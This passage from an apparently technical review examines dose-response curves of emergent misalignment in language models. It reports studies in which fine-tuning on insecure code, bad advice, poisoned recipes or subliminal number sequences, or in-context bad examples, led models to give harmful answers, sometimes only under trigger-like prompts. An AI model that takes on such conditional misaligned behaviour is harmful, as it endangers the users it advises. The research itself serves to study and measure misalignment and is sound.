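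The choice of axis also affects the shape of the curve. In Model 1, the rise from 5% to 95% occurs between about 51 and 149 examples. On a linear axis from 0 to 200, it spans about half the width of the graph. On a logarithmic axis from 1 to 1,024, it spans about one and a half of the ten doublings and looks like a sudden jump. A claim that behaviour changed abruptly is therefore incomplete without the axis scale.

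### Four ways a smooth change can look abrupt

**Saturation.** As Model 1 showed, a probability moves fastest in the middle of its range. If each unit of dose adds k to the log-odds, the slope of the probability p is

dp/d(dose) = k·p(1 − p).

The product p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 1%, so the same example moves the probability about 25 times as far at 50% as at 1%. This also distorts comparisons between models that start from different rates. A rise from 1% to 5% takes about ten times as much evidence as a rise from 50% to 54%, though both are four percentage points.

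In most studies of emergent misalignment, another language model scores each answer from 0 (misaligned) to 100 (aligned), and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30. Suppose the average score starts at 90 and falls by 10 points with each dose level, and individual scores follow a bell curve around the average with a standard deviation of 5. At level 5 the average is 40, and 2% of answers count as misaligned. At level 6 the average is 30 and the rate is 50%. At level 7 the average is 20 and the rate is 98%. Nearly all of the rise in the rate happens between levels 5 and 7, though the average score falls by the same amount at every level. If the standard deviation were 20, the rates at those three levels would be 31%, 50% and 69%.

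Real judges can make this worse by using only a few round numbers. Across 2,100 answers from one of Nadaf's misaligned models, the judge gave only ten different alignment scores, all multiples of five. The two most common, 20 and 30, made up more than four-fifths of the total. A score of 20 counts as misaligned but 30 does not, so the misalignment rate depended largely on which of the two the judge gave.

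Trying several cut-offs shows how much a result depends on the cut-off chosen. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) varied the cut-off from 50 to 90 across four models and three tasks. The rates changed, but the pattern before and after fine-tuning did not. Changing the cut-off may therefore alter conclusions about the size of an effect or the shape of a curve without altering conclusions about the effect's direction.

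Statistical significance is a cut-off too. Schreiber and Goldstein date the onset of misalignment from the last checkpoint at which models trained on insecure code did not differ significantly from models trained on secure code. Testing the same models on more questions could make smaller differences significant and move the measured onset earlier.

**Widely spaced doses.** *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* also reports that training on 1% of the bad data caused little misalignment, while 5% caused about as much as the full dataset. A small dose can therefore be enough, but the entire rise lies between two neighbouring doses, so its shape is unknown. In a dataset of 6,000 examples, those doses would be 60 and 300. If the examples acted like those in Model 1, the rate would rise smoothly from 8% to almost 100% between them.

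**Training runs that differ only in their random seed can split into two groups.** The *random seed* fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the order of the examples. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained the same models with many different seeds and found that the results often formed two clusters. In one experiment, they reset the last layers of a small Qwen model to random values and trained it on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture. When questions made up 5% of the data, most runs scored near zero because they had not learned the answer format. At 10%, some runs still scored near zero, while others scored at least 25%, the guessing rate. When questions made up more than 20% of the data, all 80 runs scored around the guessing rate or better.

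Someone who trained one model per mixture would see a sudden jump, and whether it appeared at 10% or at a higher percentage would depend on chance. Zhao and colleagues argue that the gap between the clusters is real, but that the dose changes the probability that a model ends up in the upper one, and this probability can change gradually. The clusters remained when they measured loss instead of accuracy, so using a continuous scale does not remove this problem.

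Fine-tuning normally starts every run from identical weights, so chance may matter less than in these experiments, but it still matters. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code with two seeds each, and three of the models became significantly misaligned with only one of the seeds. In Qwen3-235B, the last checkpoint without detectable misalignment was at step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. Two runs per model are too few to show whether the results form clusters or a continuous spread. If one run in five belongs to a rarer cluster, an experimenter will miss that cluster about a third of the time with five seeds and about a tenth of the time with ten.

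### How averaging hides real jumps

Suppose each of 100 runs switches from never misaligned to always misaligned at a single dose, and these doses are spread evenly between 50 and 150 examples. The average rate then climbs in a straight line from 0% at 50 examples to 100% at 150, even though every run changes abruptly. Zhao and colleagues found something similar in models learning to add long numbers. As the models grew, the most common result jumped while the average moved more smoothly.

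Averaging over questions has the same effect. One of Nadaf's misaligned models gave misaligned answers almost half the time on some questions and never on others. If each question has its own switching point, the overall curve will be smooth even if the model flips abruptly on every question. Bigelow and colleagues note that their formula fits averages of a model's behaviour better than it fits the raw data, so the fit is good evidence about the average curve but weaker evidence that the response to any single question changes smoothly.

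Plotting each seed separately, and each question where there are enough answers, shows whether a gradual average curve is made up of steep curves that rise at different doses. If it is, shifting the individual curves so that their midpoints line up makes their steepness visible.

### Log-probability margins

An experimenter can avoid the judge's cut-off by measuring how likely the model is to give particular answers. For a question q, let a⁺ be a fixed misaligned answer and a⁻ a fixed aligned one. The *log-probability margin* is

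margin = log p(a⁺ | q) − log p(a⁻ | q),

averaged over many questions. It rises as the model comes to favour the misaligned answer, even while that answer is still too unlikely to turn up in a sample. Nadaf used 195 such pairs, matched roughly for length, on 75 questions.

A margin can also move when behaviour hardly changes. Nadaf fine-tuned models on bad data from four subject areas and on a similar mixture of harmless data. The bad data raised the log-probability of the misaligned answers by 128.2, and the harmless data by 115.2. Yet the judge rated 26.9% of answers misaligned after the bad data and only 1.0% after the harmless data. Most of the shift in log-probability evidently came from fine-tuning in general. Without the harmless control, the curve would have looked like a large response to the bad data.

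The choice of fixed answers also matters. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice. The financial model had a higher judged rate (34.5%) than the medical (26.8%) and sports (27.3%) models, but their average shifts in preference on ten pairs of answers held back for validation were nearly the same, at 0.296, 0.290 and 0.290 respectively. All the fixed answers came from the medical model and may not have represented what the financial model tended to write. Margins are best for detecting small shifts, but judged rates are still needed to show that the model behaves differently.

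### Log-odds and probit scales

Judged rates are easier to interpret on a scale that stretches both ends. On the log-odds scale, Model 1 is a straight line. The *probit* scale likewise straightens the curve produced by applying a cut-off to bell-shaped scores. The probit of a rate p, Φ⁻¹(p), is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area to its left, so 16% becomes about −1. In the cut-off example, the rates of 2%, 50% and 98% become about −2, 0 and +2, which recovers the equal steps in the underlying score and removes the jump.

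Neither scale can show a rate of exactly 0% or 100%, because the point would be infinitely far away. A common fix replaces k misaligned answers out of n with (k + 0.5)/(n + 1). Zero out of 256 then becomes −2.89 on the probit scale, while zero out of 85 becomes −2.52, so the point's position depends partly on how many answers the experimenter collected. A zero in a small sample is also weak evidence that the true rate is zero. If the true rate is 1%, a sample of 100 answers will contain no misaligned ones 37% of the time. Such zeros at low doses make the later rise look more sudden than it is.

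Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, show how much regularity a change of scale can reveal. They fine-tuned five models to give unsafe or flattering advice in one subject area, and measured how often the same behaviour appeared there and in areas outside the training data. They varied the learning rate across six orders of magnitude in all five models, and varied dataset size, length of training and other settings in one of them. When training could change every layer, the two rates followed

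Φ⁻¹(untrained rate) ≈ α + β·Φ⁻¹(trained rate),

with roughly the same intercept α and slope β for all the models. In all 14 pairs of trained and untrained areas that they plotted together, the line explained at least 90% of the variance.

For example, if α = −1 and β = 0.5, the untrained rate rises only from 7% to 16% as the trained rate rises from 16% to 50%, but it rises from 31% to 50% as the trained rate rises from 84% to 98%. In percentages, broad misalignment would seem to rise sharply once the model had nearly mastered the narrow task, even though the relation is a straight line on the probit scale. Schreiber and Goldstein report a similar sequence for insecure code, where on average 93% of the coding skill was in place before misalignment became detectable. They used different measures, so the probit relation may not explain their result, but it is a possibility to rule out before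 treating a late rise as a separate stage of learning.

The regularity has exceptions. When Mukherjee and colleagues predicted each model's results from a line fitted to the other four, the median share of variance explained was 94% for flattery but 67% for unsafe advice. The slope from extreme sports to medicine was 0.16 for OLMo-3-7B and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the other models. Training only the last three layers generally gave a shallower slope for unsafe advice than training only the first three. The listed training settings include only one seed. Because the line relates two responses to each other, it does not show whether either rose smoothly with the dose.

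### Testing for a threshold

An experimenter who suspects a threshold should first test widely spaced doses to find where the behaviour changes, then test many doses within that range, training new models with new seeds. Reusing the first runs would bias the result towards a jump, because the range was chosen for a change in those runs that may have been due to chance.

The next step is to fit a smooth model and a threshold model to the same data. A common yardstick is the *Akaike information criterion*,

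AIC = 2k − 2 ln L,

where k is the number of quantities the model has to estimate and L is the probability it gives to the observed data at its best fit. Lower is better, and a difference of less than about 2 is usually too small to decide between models. For a rate, the smooth model should be an S-shaped curve. A straight line would be a poor rival, since even data from Model 1 could favour a line with a bend in it simply because probabilities level off.

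*Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) describes an apparent threshold that a larger sample did not support. The experiments simulated groups of ten AI agents under growing pressure to take part in coercion. The dose, delivered through prompts rather than training, was the share of agents given an added instruction to refuse harm and protect the vulnerable. A pilot in Japanese tested 11 doses with only two runs at each, and its results suggested a threshold. With so few runs, a single unusual one can change the shape of the curve.

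Fukui later analysed 1,174 runs in 16 languages, using doses of 0%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 100%. For two measures of group behaviour, Fukui compared a straight line with a line that bends at 50%. The AIC differences were 1.5 and −1.9, and the standard set in advance required the bent line to win by more than 2. Fukui concludes that the response was gradual and that there is "no safe dose". The first conclusion is reasonable as far as a bend at 50% is concerned, but the second goes too far. The test did not look for a bend at any other dose, and thresholds at different doses in different languages could have averaged out to a straight line.

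### What a dose-response report should contain

- The dose axis, what stayed constant along it, and the dose in other units where possible (examples, tokens and training steps).
- All the dose levels, with a note of which ones the experimenter added after seeing early results.
- The number of misaligned answers and the total at each dose, including zeros, plotted both as percentages and on a log-odds or probit scale.
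- The judge, the full spread of its scores, the results at several cut-offs, and the share of incoherent answers at each dose.
- A log-probability margin or other continuous measure, with the same measure after harmless training.
- A separate curve for each seed, and for each question where the data allow. Error estimates should treat the question as the unit, because repeated answers to one question tend to be alike.
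- The fit of both a smooth model and a threshold model, and how sharp a threshold would have to be for the experiment to detect it.

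## What dose-response experiments on language models have found

Most fine-tuning experiments on language models test a few widely spaced doses with a few runs at each, so they show the dose at which misalignment appears more clearly than the shape of the dose-response curve. Experiments with prompts and steering are easier to repeat and have produced the most complete curves.

### Share of bad data

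In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, varying only the proportion of bad ones. One series mixed secure and insecure code, and another mixed correct and subtly incorrect health advice. They then asked each model 44 questions and counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical.

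With health advice, misalignment appeared when a quarter of the examples were bad. With code, it appeared only at three-quarters, and even then it was mild. The researchers summarise this as a threshold between 25% and 75%, but those figures are the onsets of two separate curves. Insecure code also caused less misalignment than bad advice when all the data were bad. A weaker effect needs a larger share of bad data before a test can detect it, so the two curves could have the same shape despite their different onsets.

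The threshold varies between datasets. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, 5% of the bad career advice had about as much effect as the whole dataset. Developers can therefore learn little about one dataset's safe share by measuring another's.

The threshold also depends on how the experimenter asks the questions. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful chat, with at least three seeds per mixture. On eight standard questions, the misalignment rate stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 in every mixture up to 90% insecure code. They then repeated the questions with an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, which resembles the training data. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 31.2%. With 90%, the rates were 25.0%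 and 43.3%.

The same GPT-4o models produce two very different curves. The rate has almost levelled off by 20% insecure code under the code-like prompt, but is still close to zero at 90% under the standard prompt. In the original experiment, GPT-4o trained on pure insecure code had a rate of 20% on the same eight questions, which implies that the second curve rises steeply between 90% and 100%. The amount of insecure code hardly changes over that range, so it probably doesn't cause the rise. More likely, even a little ordinary chat in the training data teaches the model to behave normally in ordinary chat, and this effect is lost when the last of that chat is removed.

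The subject matter can also act as a cue. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which only the ones with fish contained poison. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, but never to a user who was bored on a road trip.

The effect also differed between questions. Under the code-like prompt, the average rate rose steadily with the share of insecure code, but the rate for some questions peaked at an intermediate share and then fell, and for others the behavior appeared abruptly beyond a threshold. To rule out chance, Dubiński and colleagues trained six models at each of three shares and found that the 95% confidence intervals for peak and trough did not overlap. A persona that only grew stronger with every bad example would not produce such peaks, so something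 else must also vary with the mixture.

### Number of training examples

Betley and colleagues report that emergent misalignment increased with the size of the dataset, but not with repeated training on the same examples. Selection by evidence predicts this, because a repeated example adds no new evidence about the character. The same result would also occur if the model had fully learned a new habit on the first pass.

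Vir and Bhatnagar (2025) report a much more abrupt response in *Subliminal Corruption*. They studied *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output seems unrelated to the trait. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, to correct users' false statements and another to agree with them, which it did more than 90% of the time. The agreeable copy generated 10,000 sequences of random numbers. The researchers then fine-tuned further copies of the corrective model on 100, 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 or 8,000 of these sequences.

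At 250 sequences, the rate of agreement with false statements reached about 94%, a rise of more than 50 percentage points. At higher doses it stayed within about 10 points of that level. Vir and Bhatnagar call this a sharp phase transition, but they report no repeat runs or error bars, and the jump falls between two neighbouring doses. A smooth curve could easily fit the same points. For example, if the rate rose from 44% to 94% between 100 and 250 sequences, Model 1 would fit this if each sequence added just 0.02 to the log-odds.

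The measurement is also weak because a small text-similarity model judged the replies, and it could have misclassified garbled text from a model that had just trained on numbers. A control group trained on numbers from the original GPT-2 stayed close to that model on five custom measures of alignment, which suggests that the source of the numbers mattered, but both groups got worse on public tests. Even a confirmed jump would not show where the trait came from. The original GPT-2 may already have had some tendency to agree with users, which the corrective training may then have hidden.

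### Training time

Betley and colleagues tracked misalignment during fine-tuning by sampling answers and measuring the log-probabilities of particular words. In one test, they took a reply in which the model wishes for something to happen to its enemies and compared the probabilities of "torture" and "convince" as the next word. They concluded that misalignment emerges gradually.

*Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs* (Arnold and Lörch, 2025) describes a rapid transition instead. According to Schreiber and Goldstein's summary, the model's style and persona changed first and its alignment last, and alignment accounted for only about 3% of the total change in behaviour. The two accounts may therefore be compatible, because a model's overall output can change quickly, mostly in style, while the small part that concerns its values changes in a different pattern.

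According to *An Emergent Mirage*, Turner and colleagues (2025) found a transition in the weights of a very small adapter. The paper describes an attempt to reproduce it by training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice. At each point in training, the researchers compared the direction the adapter had moved over the previous five steps with its direction over the next five. The adapter turned suddenly at about step 200 in the first round of training, but not in later rounds. These turns did not consistently coincide with changes in misalignment, so a sudden turn in the weights is poor evidence that behaviour changed suddenly.

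Schreiber and Goldstein provide the broadest evidence on timing. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and tested each with 720 sentence completions. Only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became significantly misaligned with both random seeds. Both have more than 200 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and larger models tended to become more misaligned.

Misalignment appeared late in the models' learning of the coding task, but not always late in the training run. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the last checkpoint without detectable misalignment was at step 8 of 40 with both seeds, when the model had already learned 93% of the task with one seed and all of it with the other. For the three models that became misaligned with only one seed, that checkpoint came between steps 28 and 36.

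Misalignment began earlier with reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned on the same test, on average after learning about 39% of the task. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that medical advice overlaps with the test's questions about harm and safety, whereas code does not. Part of the early rise may therefore be the trained behaviour itself, and the time of onset partly reflects how similar the training data are to the test.

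Even with the same code data, models could lose truthfulness before or after they learned most of the coding task. With one seed, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the version without assistant training, began to lose truthfulness after step 3, when it had learned only 6% of the task. In most other cases, truthfulness declined after the model had learned nearly all of the task. A late decline could mean that the model builds a broad disposition on top of a narrow skill, but Model 1 also allows an existing character to emerge late.

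### Examples in the prompt

In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) placed 16 examples of bad medical, financial or sports advice in the prompts of 11 models, then asked the models questions on other subjects. Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave misaligned answers 21.4% of the time (95% confidence interval 17.3% to 25.5%). The rate was 6.4% for xAI's Grok 4, 1.6% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, and zero for two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 Next. Without the examples, the models gave no misaligned answers apart from one borderline case.

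Examples that were not harmful also led to misaligned answers. Sixteen common misconceptions, such as the belief that red makes bulls angry, raised Gemini 3 Pro's rate of misaligned answers to 24.2%. Afonin and colleagues varied the number of misconceptions from 2 to 32 for Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking. The rate rose with the number of examples in both models, but more steeply in Gemini, which already gave misaligned answers with two examples.

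These results help explain why Betley's group saw no emergent misalignment in GPT-4o after putting up to 256 examples of insecure code in its prompt. Afonin and colleagues tried 64 such examples on four Gemini and Qwen models and also found none, though other kinds of bad advice did affect some of the same models. They suspect the format is responsible, since a prompt full of code tends to make the model answer in code. When asked for help with a hangover, for example, Qwen3 Max started writing a web application. The null result in GPT-4o may therefore be due to the choice of examples, rather than because prompts can't cause emergent misalignment in that model.

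Afonin and colleagues also kept the number of examples at 16 and varied how many of the answers were false:

| False answers among the 16 examples | Gemini 3 Pro | Grok 4 | Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| 8 | 1.6% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| 12 | 7.9% | 6.4% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 16 | 24.2% | 7.7% | 4.5% | 3.8% |

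Gemini 3 Pro's rate rises from 7.9% to 24.2% over the last step, which on the log-odds scale is a slightly smaller increase (1.3 units) than the step before it (1.7 units). Grok 4's rate barely rises over the last step. So the same doses produce differently shaped curves in different models, with no sign of a shared threshold.

It is also unclear whether these curves measure a change of character. Afonin and colleagues found that 67% of the written reasoning traces behind misaligned answers mentioned harm, danger or recklessness. In one, Gemini 3 Pro compared giving safe advice with continuing the pattern of wrong answers, and decided to continue the pattern. An instruction to prioritise safety cut Gemini's rate of misaligned answers from 24.2% to 1.2%, about the same rate as when only two of the 16 examples had false answers. An instruction to prioritise the context raised it to 41.2%. At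 least some of the behaviour may therefore be a mimic in the sense introduced earlier, with the model giving the answers of a reckless character because it takes the prompt as a request to continue a pattern.

Bigelow and colleagues propose a formula in which the starting value, the evidence and the steering add up in log-odds. It predicts an S-shaped response to in-context examples. They tested it mainly on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five personas: psychopathic, Machiavellian, narcissistic, morally nihilistic, and convinced that life has no meaning. Each prompt contained up to 128 questions about whether the model would make a given statement, each followed by the yes-or-no answer that matched the persona. They then measured the probability of a matching answer to a new question, so they needed neither an automatic judge nor a cut-off.

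The curves were S-shaped, and steering moved them left or right as predicted. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to data from some steering strengths and used it to predict behaviour at others. The correlation between the predicted probabilities and the model's actual ones was 0.98. This is the best quantitative account of any curve discussed here, but the examples and the test concerned the same persona, so the experiment did not measure spread to unrelated behaviour. The researchers also chose personas that the model picked up quickly, so that the whole curve would fit within 128 examples. The formula fails at high steering strengths, and steering had no clear effect on some other models.

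### Injecting a structure the model already has

In the experiments above, researchers inferred a latent persona from behaviour. Nadaf instead started with the reckless-speaker directions described earlier, which he had saved before any harmful fine-tuning, and added them to the original Qwen model at increasing strengths.

As steering strength increased, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%. The slope of this curve, which Nadaf had chosen in advance as the main measure, was 2.21 (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 3.98), so the direction of the effect is clear but its size is uncertain. A random vector of the same size caused no misalignment at any strength, though Nadaf tried only one. At the top strength, the steered model was more misaligned than the fine-tuned comparison model on seven of the eight standard questions.

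These results show no sign of an abrupt switch. The curve gets steeper with each increase in strength when measured in percentages, but the last two steps are similar in log-odds, at about 1.4 and 1.2.

This result is a counterexample to part of the simple proposal, because the behaviour responded gradually to directions that were in the model before the exposure. A graded curve therefore cannot show that a disposition is new.

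However, steering skips the first stage of fine-tuning, in which bad examples activate the structure that then changes the answers. Nadaf's curve shows that the second stage, from structure to answers, can be gradual. The first could still be abrupt, with training suddenly starting to use the reckless directions at some dose. To find out, researchers would have to measure the internal structure while varying the training data.

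### Whether the internal change comes first

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found that when only 5% of the training data were bad, the model's "toxic persona" feature was already substantially more active, though the misalignment score was still 0%. This happened with both code and health advice. The researchers suggest using such features as an early warning of misalignment.

This fits the idea that a small exposure activates a latent persona before it shows in behaviour, but a difference in sensitivity between the two measurements could produce the same result. The feature's activity can rise by any amount, while an answer counts towards the misalignment score only if it crosses a threshold. Nadaf's weakest injection, for instance, made only 0.3% of answers misaligned, a rate that a small sample could easily miss. The toxic persona feature could therefore seem to change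 first even if the feature and the behaviour changed together.

The behavioural test may also have missed misalignment that was already there. Dubiński and colleagues found that 5% insecure code in the training data was enough to produce misaligned answers when the prompt resembled that data. They diluted the insecure code with chat rather than secure code, so their result does not apply directly. Still, a feature that is active in an apparently normal model could be a sign of a masked disposition that the right prompt would reveal at once.

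The method also could not reliably have revealed a new persona. The researchers trained their sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activity while it processed pre-training text, so it describes later activity using features that were useful for that text. If fine-tuning had also built a new mechanism, the autoencoder might have missed it or spread it across older features. The early rise is good evidence that fine-tuning uses an existing mechanism, but it doesn't rule out that fine-tuning also adds a new one.

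Nadaf calculated how the first fine-tuning update on insecure code would change the log-probability margin between misaligned and aligned answers, and compared this with the first update on the same code presented as educational. The insecure version pushed the margin further towards misalignment on 69% of the 75 questions. But the difference was only about 7% of the push that both versions shared, and ordinary chat data pushed slightly more strongly in the same direction than insecure code did.

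In this case the internal signal did not predict the difference in behavior between models trained on the different datasets. After 375 steps, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the educational version. An early internal change is therefore useful only if the experimenter has checked that harmless training does not also produce it.

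### Whether any curve has separated the two origins

Several studies report jumps, but at points with no obvious pattern: below 5% bad data for career advice, near 250 number sequences for GPT-2, and after step 8 of 40 for DeepSeek-V3.1. Nobody has yet reproduced a jump in the same model using closely spaced doses and many seeds. The smoothest curves come from prompting and steering, where experimenters can test many doses and sometimes read probabilities directly. It is therefore impossible to say whether fine-tuning changes behaviour more abruptly than prompting does or whether researchers have only measured it more coarsely.

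Comparing models with different training histories might be more informative than studying one dose-response curve closely. If fine-tuning unmasks a bad character by wearing down safety training, a model without safety training should be easier to misalign. The OpenAI researchers tested this with a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. After fine-tuning on bad advice, it was about as misaligned as ordinary GPT-4o after the same fine-tuning. But with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own answers instead of giving it answers to copy, versions of o3-mini without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the standard version.

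The first result counts against the idea that safety training is the main restraint, and the second supports it. However, the fine-tuning comparison used the full dose, and both models may have been close to their maximum at that dose. If safety training only delays misalignment, as in Model 1, the two models would differ at smaller doses.

Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with better initial alignment deteriorated more when trained on insecure code, with a correlation of −0.60. They take this as a sign that fine-tuning erodes existing alignment rather than creating something new. But a model with a higher initial score has more room to decline, and they acknowledge that the correlation may reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning.

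No study has yet compared the dose-response curve of a disposition known to be new with that of one known to be old. An additional experiment by Bigelow and colleagues is a rough substitute. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct sentences from financial news with the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" swapped, so the model had to learn an arbitrary code from the examples. The model could probably already learn such codes in general, but it is unlikely to have had a tendency to use this one. Even so, its response to the number of examples and the strength of steering was similar to its response for the personas, and the same formula described both.

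## Measuring how much information the exposure supplied

Under the simple proposal, a latent persona should need only a small dose, but the number of examples is a poor measure of dose, because one example can rule out nearly every alternative and a thousand copies of it add almost nothing. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) propose measuring in bits how much information fine-tuning adds. They designed the measure to distinguish capabilities that training draws out from those it teaches, so applying it to dispositions needs a separate argument.

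### Excess description length

The calculation starts from the *loss* on each training example, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*, which equals about 1.44 bits. A loss of 2.0 nats means the model gave the correct answer a probability of 14%, and a loss of 0.1 nats means 90%.

Loss is also the length of a message. Suppose Alice has fine-tuned a model and wants Bob to have it too. Bob has the same starting model, the same training recipe and all the questions, but none of the answers. Alice sends him the answers one by one, in a code based on the model's current predictions, so more surprising answers take more bits. After each answer they both train their copies on it, which keeps the copies identical. By the end Bob has Alice's model. The total length of her message is the sum of the losses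 on the answers, each measured just before the model trained on that answer.

Some of that message is detail that even the finished model cannot predict. Its average loss on new test examples of the same kind gives an estimate of how much. *Excess description length* (EDL) subtracts this part:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L,

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i before the model learns from it, n is the number of examples, and L is the final model's test loss. If training goes through the data several times, only the first pass counts towards the sum, but later passes can lower L and so raise the EDL.

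Two hypothetical models both start with a loss of 2.0 nats and end with a test loss of 0.1. In the first, the losses on successive examples are 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1. They add up to 2.6, and subtracting 3 × 0.1 leaves an EDL of 2.3 nats, or about 3.3 bits. Each further example would add 0.1 to both the sum and the amount subtracted, so the EDL would stay the same. In the second model, the loss falls evenly from 2.0 to 0.1 over 1,000 examples. The average loss is 1.05, so the sum is 1,050, and subtracting 1,000 × 0.1 leaves 950 nats, or about 1,370 bits. The second model absorbed about 400 times as much information as the first, although both started and ended with the same loss.

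Random answers give an EDL of about zero, because a model can memorise them but cannot use them to predict new ones. But a single example can be very informative. If a model assigns equal probability to eight rules and the answer fits only one of them, the model gave that answer a probability of one in eight, so the example supplies three bits and rules out the other seven rules.

Measuring in bits also removes an ambiguity in Model 1. The reckless character started at odds of about 1 to 400 and took 10, 98 or nearly 1,000 examples to rise, depending on the strength of the evidence. For a learner that weighs evidence perfectly, the total excess loss is the logarithm of the factor by which the character's probability grew. That probability grew about 400-fold in all three cases, so the total is about 6 nats, or 8.7 bits, in each.

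### The signatures of eliciting and teaching

*Bits That Count*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, applied EDL to arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Eliciting a capability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. A few bits from a single example often unlocked a large part of a model's best performance.

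Donoway and colleagues preview experiments on Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. As the dataset grew, the EDL per token fell steadily when training elicited a capability, but rose at first when training taught one. They explain the rise by comparing learning to collecting a set of coupons. If a task has many separate parts, each new part a model learns makes more of the test predictable. In their simplified version of this process, the EDL per example peaks when the number of examples is about 1.8 times the number of parts.

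Adapters, which have limited room for new information, offer another way to distinguish elicited capabilities from taught ones. An adapter began to do worse than full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter for elicited capabilities, and at more than 1 bit for taught ones. No theory yet explains why the thresholds have these values.

The best evidence that these signatures reflect a model's history comes from experiments that changed it. Donoway and colleagues first taught some models a relevant skill, such as multiplication written with operator symbols. This lowered the information thresholds for the target task by a factor of about 10 to 100, and the results now looked like elicitation.

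The worked cases show where the rising and falling curves come from. The table gives the EDL per example, in nats, if training stops after the stated number of examples. The last column applies the same formula to Model 1, where each example adds 0.06 to the log-odds.

| Examples | Loss falls almost at once | Loss falls evenly over 1,000 examples | Model 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.010 | 0.0001 |
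| 100 | 0.023 | 0.096 | 0.024 |
| 1,000 | 0.0023 | 0.95 | 0.006 |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.095 | 0.0006 |

Model 1 is a case of unmasking because the character was available from the start, but its EDL per example still rises and then falls, as it does in teaching. It rises at first because weak evidence hardly changes the model's predictions until a lot of it has accumulated, so an early rise is poor evidence that a disposition is new. Total EDL is more informative, because in Model 1 it never exceeds 8.7 bits.

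### Counting trained parameters

A cruder way to limit the information training can add is to let it change very few numbers. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) trained only 200 numbers, which a fixed random map spread over all the weights of the language model RoBERTa. This gave 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning on a paraphrase recognition test.

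*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) reports that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. A logistic curve fitted the relation between the number of parameters trained and the share of the gap recovered, across several model families, sizes and kinds of task. The paper offers this result only as a potential way to tell elicitation from teaching.

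Those counts convert roughly into bits. According to *How much can language models memorize?*, GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, so 100 parameters could hold about 360 bits. That figure is an average over whole models, though. A parameter stored at 16-bit precision could in principle hold 16 bits, so a safer ceiling for 100 parameters is 1,600 bits.

The number of parameters needed depends heavily on the training method. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which it initially scored 76%. With 13 trainable parameters, reinforcement learning raised the score to 91%, but supervised fine-tuning, which copies worked answers, raised it only to 83%. Supervised training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Both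 methods started from the same model, so what it already knew cannot explain the difference. Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised training makes a model store every detail of the answers it copies, relevant or not, whereas a reward indicates which details matter.

A large exposure can also leave only a small stored change, so the size of the change is not a measure of the information supplied. Thirteen parameters at 16 bits each hold 208 bits. The training run that found them used three passes through 7,500 problems with four attempts at each, and the resulting 90,000 right-or-wrong rewards could carry up to 90,000 bits.

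The number of trainable parameters needed also depends on the task, so a high number may only mean that the task is harder. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) found that an image classifier needed more trainable parameters for a dataset with 100 categories than a nearly identical network needed for one with 10.

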